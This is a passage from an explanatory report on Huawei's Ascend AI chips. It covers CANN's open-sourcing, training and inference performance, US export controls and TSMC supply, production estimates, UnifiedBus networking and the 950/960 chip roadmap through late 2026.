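| CANN's operator and communication libraries, graph engine, runtime and drivers | Open source by 31 December 2025 | Open in CANN 8.5.0 |
| Virtual instruction set | Open interfaces by the same date | Huawei opened a library of instructions on 27 December |
| Compiler | Open interfaces by the same date | Absent from the list of open modules |
| Mind application tools | Open source by the same date | Status unclear from the CANN release note |
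| openPangu models | Open source, no date given | Weights and inference code for a large model in August 2026 |

The first and third rows follow Huawei's *Open Source Updates*, the release note for CANN 8.5.0, which covers the 910B and 910C product generations. It mentions the Mind tools only as compatible versions. CANN's *PTO Tile Library* (2025) contains working implementations of the virtual instructions, so Huawei opened more than an interface for them. The library should make it easier to move operators between chip generations, and it added support for a newer generation in March 2026.

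That month, Huawei (2026) announced that it had "fully open-sourced" CANN. That claim is too strong if it covers the compiler, BiSheng, which turns operator code into programs the chip can run. BiSheng remains part of CANN's toolset, but neither the announcement nor the release note lists it among the open components. The release note also names no license for CANN, and a license can restrict how others use published code, for instance on competing chips. TorchNPU has a permissive BSD license.

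Because CANN's code is now open, outsiders can inspect and repair operators instead of waiting for Huawei. Open code alone does not make CANN a match for Nvidia's CUDA, which won its developers while remaining closed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source*.

### Training large models on Ascend

Engineers often judge a training system by its utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reached 30.0%, up from a baseline of 18.9% on 4,000 chips. Much of the improvement came from sending data between chips during calculations instead of after them, and from managing memory more selectively. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar methods raised utilization for a smaller model by 35% relative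 to its baseline.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Ascend 910C chips to further train an even larger model that Huawei had not designed, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The institute started from a public recipe that reached 11.67% utilization and raised this to 34.22% through extensive tuning.

The institute found several causes of the poor start. Communication between chips took 52% of the device time. A single training step launched more than 200,000 operators, many of which did little except copy numbers or convert their format. The slowest operator, part of the model's sparse attention, took 17% of the computing time, but the vector units were calculating for less than a tenth of its run. The rest of that time went mainly on locating and moving scattered data. By contrast, the main matrix multiplications kept the cube busy 85% to 95% of the time. The engineers divided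 the model differently among the chips, merged small operators and had an AI agent tune the large ones.

These results show that Ascend can train very large models at reasonable efficiency, but a team without the skills to tune the software might get a third of the speed. In August 2026, Huawei also released openPangu-2.0-Pro, a 505-billion-parameter model. According to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026), Huawei said it did all of the initial training on the 910B, without Nvidia GPUs.

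DeepSeek's own use of Ascend for training is less clear. Huawei said its chips helped train V4, but Quartz (2026) reported that their share of the work was unknown.

### Serving DeepSeek's models

Ascend has had more visible success with inference. Engineers from Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow served DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the engineers divided the chips into groups. One group read the prompts and another generated the answers, while a shared pool of memory kept earlier results for reuse. The engineers also wrote specialized operators and placed a single expert on each die.

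Each chip processed 6,688 input tokens (short pieces of text) per second and generated 1,943, with less than 50 milliseconds between the tokens of an answer. When the engineers cut that limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve fewer users at once. Relative to peak computing power, the first two rates were higher than published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The comparison therefore shows how well the software used the chips and doesn't establish that an Ascend chip was faster than an Nvidia one.

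DeepSeek has since built its own inference software, DeepInfer, for both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It first released the code in October 2026, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported. On 1 December it added the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

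The wait is short largely because of caching. DeepSeek could reuse earlier results for 97.2% of the input, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek Goes Open Source Again* (2026). That leaves an average of about 2,800 new tokens per request. According to the same article, DeepSeek had not released all of the system that manages this cache across machines, or the software that balances work between copies of the model. Another company could reuse the operators and scheduling code under their Apache 2.0 license, but would have to supply the unreleased parts itself to match the whole service.

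*DeepSeek Open-Sources Production-Grade Ascend Inference Code* (Ye, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also put its revenue at 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak prices. This shows that Ascend is handling paid work at scale, but it does not establish a profit because it leaves out the cost of hardware and electricity. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference, and currently has no plans to train models on them (TechNode, 2026).

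## How the chip roadmap unfolded under US export controls

Xu launched the Ascend 910 in Shenzhen on 23 August 2019, a few months late. 张 reports in *解局:华为发布最强算力AI处理器 昇腾910是什么大招* that the chip reached its promised speed. The actual power saving may be smaller than the 40 W Xu announced, because TechInsights lists 310 W for the chip and 350 W for the complete accelerator card.

At the launch, Xu claimed that the Ascend 910 was nearly twice as fast on ResNet-50 as an unnamed rival, but the 910 ran MindSpore and the rival ran TensorFlow. This software difference probably explains most of the lead. TechInsights later reported almost the same speed for the 910, 1,787 images per second, and put it 9% ahead of the V100, which implies about 1,640 for the V100. Xu's figure for the unnamed card was 965. If that card was a V100, software alone had made it 70% faster in the later comparison.

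In September 2019 Huawei unveiled the Atlas 900, a cluster of thousands of Ascend 910 chips. It trained ResNet-50 in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Extends AI Footprint With Launch of World Fastest Training Cluster*. TechInsights dates the first shipments of the 910's card and server to early 2020.

### The loss of TSMC

On 16 May 2019, before the Ascend 910 launched, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse. This restricted American suppliers, including the makers of the design software HiSilicon used. But the rules generally covered a foreign-made product only if controlled American content exceeded 25% of its value,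 so TSMC could keep making the 910.

BIS closed that gap in 2020 with a "foreign direct product" rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, however little American content they contain. From May, a foundry using American equipment needed a license to make chips Huawei had designed. TSMC could finish orders already in production but had to ship them by 14 September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy those as substitutes.

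In an undated profile, TechInsights concluded that Huawei could no longer supply systems with the 910, although customers could still rent it in Huawei's cloud. It wrote that until Huawei resolved the sanctions, "realizing its AI dream will be impossible". The profile mentions Huawei's fall in revenue in 2021 and treats Nvidia's A100 as the leading competitor, so it probably dates from late 2021 or early 2022.

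This forecast was soon wrong about whether Huawei could sell AI chips, since the 910B appeared in 2022. TechInsights was more accurate in expecting the sanctions to block a move to 5 nm. A 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry, at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million in the same area.

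### Who made the 910B and 910C

SMIC made 910B dies on a 7 nm process. Export controls kept it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it had to expose the same layer several times to form fine patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects.

TSMC's dies also reached Huawei, despite the 2020 rules. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the later 910C that also found TSMC dies, as well as memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

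The number of these dies is less certain. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put it at more than two million, citing government sources. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. The 910C contains two dies, so these sales would have required about 2.4 million dies. If both figures are roughly right, TSMC may have made most of the dies behind Huawei's recovery.

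The chips also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted its sale to China, setting a bandwidth limit that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The rule covered foreign manufacturers that relied on American technology, including Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026.

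In May 2025, BIS warned in guidance that Huawei had probably obtained the 910B, 910C and a planned 910D in breach of US rules, and that anyone who used them without authorization risked penalties. The guidance applied an existing ban on dealing in illegally exported goods. BIS first said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" would break the rules, but soon removed that phrase.

### How many chips Huawei makes

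In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not explain the figure. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 800,000. Stockpiled TSMC dies may account for part of the difference if Kessler counted only what Chinese factories could make.

For 2026 Epoch estimates 1.5 million, which it reaches by adding up the sources of memory:

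- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with a cheaper memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. But half of the total comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Epoch counts these chips as 880,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's 2026 output is 23 million, about 25 times as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This does not fit Epoch's figures, because a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, close to what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

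A more realistic limit is the supply of Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other source, Epoch estimates that its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, and Nvidia should go from having 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 to 11 times as much in 2028. But the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte should rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Together, these figures give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

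### Older process nodes, more chips

In his 2025 speech, Xu said that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time and that Huawei could rely only on the nodes available to it. It would therefore make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. He told China Daily that individual Huawei chips trailed Nvidia's because sanctions kept the company from using TSMC, but that three decades of networking experience had helped it build larger systems.

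The first was the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, launched in March 2025 with up to 384 Ascend 910Cs and 300 PFLOPS:

300 PFLOPS ÷ 384 ≈ 780 TFLOPS per chip

The Ascend 910C is three times as fast as the 2019 Ascend 910 because it has two dies, each about 1.5 times as fast as the original chip. These figures are based on Huawei's specifications. Cottier and Bye, who rate the 910C at 0.76 of an H100, also rely on the company's disclosures.

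The approach uses a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW. Cottier and Bye think the site has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs. That is 1.5 kW per chip, or roughly 580 kW for a full SuperPoD, before cooling. The equipment uses 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, while an Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch's independent estimates come from a model of the site's cooling and its chips' efficiency, not from meter readings.

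### How UnifiedBus links the chips

Linking chips helps only if they can exchange data fast enough. Xu said that copper cables could connect at most two cabinets, and that optical cables reached further but were not reliable enough. Huawei addressed these problems with UnifiedBus, a set of rules for moving data between chips, and with redesigned optical parts. The system detects a fault in an optical path and switches to another in about 100 nanoseconds, and Xu said its range was more than 200 meters.

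UnifiedBus also uses the same protocol within and between cabinets, whereas Nvidia uses NVLink for fast connections inside a rack and InfiniBand for the wider network. Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, said that moving data between NVLink and InfiniBand took at least microseconds, while UnifiedBus needed about 150 nanoseconds, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026).

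Xu told TMTPost in *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* that foreign companies "still cannot build a supernode like Huawei's" (a supernode is another name for a SuperPoD). Epoch AI thinks Nvidia could build one but has less reason to, because its chips are powerful enough to keep most of the heavy communication within a rack of 72. A larger system would also need more switches and optical parts, which use power and break down.

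Larger systems also make it harder to give every chip full bandwidth. In the 384-chip system, all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. The next model, the Atlas 950, is too big for that. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a full system of 8,192 chips. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip may have to share congested links, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the system-wide bandwidth figures needed to judge how well this works.

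Xu claimed that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144. But it would also have 56.8 times as many processors, so by his figures it would take about 8.5 Ascend chips to match one Nvidia GPU.

### The 2025 roadmap

Xu promised a new generation of chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last:

| Chip | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Planned date |
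|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | First quarter of 2026 |
| 950DT | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 960 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| 970 | 4 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | Fourth quarter of 2028 |

FP8 and FP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. The 950's speed of 1 PFLOPS is not directly comparable with the 910C's 780 TFLOPS, which is for 16-bit numbers. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rates the 950 at half an H100, which makes it about a third slower than the 910C on that scale. The rating leaves out some of the 950's advantages, such as direct support for FP8 and FP4 and faster links to other chips.

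Epoch AI attributes the 950's smaller computing dies to manufacturing. The 910C has two computing dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−AD), where A is die area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. SMIC would also get more of the smaller dies from each wafer.

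The 950PR and 950DT have the same computing die but different memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, repeatedly fetching its parameters from memory. The 950PR is for the first stage, and the 950DT is for the second stage and for training.

Xu called the PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type of memory with less bandwidth. The PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is half that of the 910C, and in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the computing dies to be HBM. If Epoch is right, Huawei designed the PR to work without HBM because HBM was scarce, and saved its supply for the DT, which has 4 TB/s of bandwidth.

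### The 2026 revision

In September 2026 David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, brought forward the next generation of chips, announcing a 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the training version is now three quarters ahead of schedule. The new roadmap also extends to an Ascend 980 in 2029.

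Some specifications improved too. The 960DT will have 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The capacity matches what Xu's promise of doubling implied, and the bandwidth is 20% higher than it implied. Shilov reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) that the 960PR's FP4 speed was double what he had expected.

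The FP8 speed does not seem to have changed. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes a system of 4,096 chips with up to 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8, which is still about 2 PFLOPS per chip. Somala and Bye explain that Huawei has redesigned the chips to favor lower precision, which allows more calculations on the same silicon. Models that work well with 4-bit numbers will benefit most.

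### Did the 950 arrive on time?

According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, though Xu said in September that volumes were still fairly small.

The record of the 950DT and the Atlas 950 is less clear. Huawei first showed the Atlas 950 publicly in July, according to *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026). On 17 September, TechNode reported Huawei's statement that 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. But according to Huxiu, Xu told reporters at the same conference that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing and that volume supply should begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. Both statements could be true if the systems already in use had 950PRs.

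The first cluster with 950DTs began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), so the chip met its fourth-quarter date, at least in small numbers. It is unclear whether any customer has a full Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips.

Xu's timetable also casts some doubt on the new date for the 960DT, because Huawei may begin supplying the 950DT in volume in the same quarter it launches the 960DT as its replacement. Either the 950DT will be the leading model only briefly, or the first 960DTs will be scarce.

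### Supply and scale at the end of 2026

Xu said Huawei was selling every chip it could make and that sales would depend on supply, according to Huxiu. He expected the worldwide shortage to last until about 2029, and somewhat longer in China. He also thought Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but conceded that Nvidia's share there was hard to measure.

Deliveries have still grown quickly. Huawei had installed more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. At full capacity, 1,000 systems would hold 384,000 chips, less than half the number of 910Cs that Cottier and Bye think Huawei had sold by March 2026. Many customers must therefore use the chips in smaller servers.

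Xu said Chinese customers came first and only small quantities would go abroad. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, described this as the end of the global launch. But Huawei does rent the chips to foreign customers. It opened its Ascend 950 cloud service in China on 30 September and overseas on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The November 950DT cluster is also for foreign customers, although it is in China.

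Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much computing capacity Huawei had at the data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much computing equipment those units could cool, and worked out which chips Huawei could have installed by then. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

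A fourth building should raise Horinger's capacity to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December. Epoch AI expects a fifth, with Ascend 950s, to add 37,000 in early 2028, for a total of 141,000. The fifth building would use 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW at the site today.
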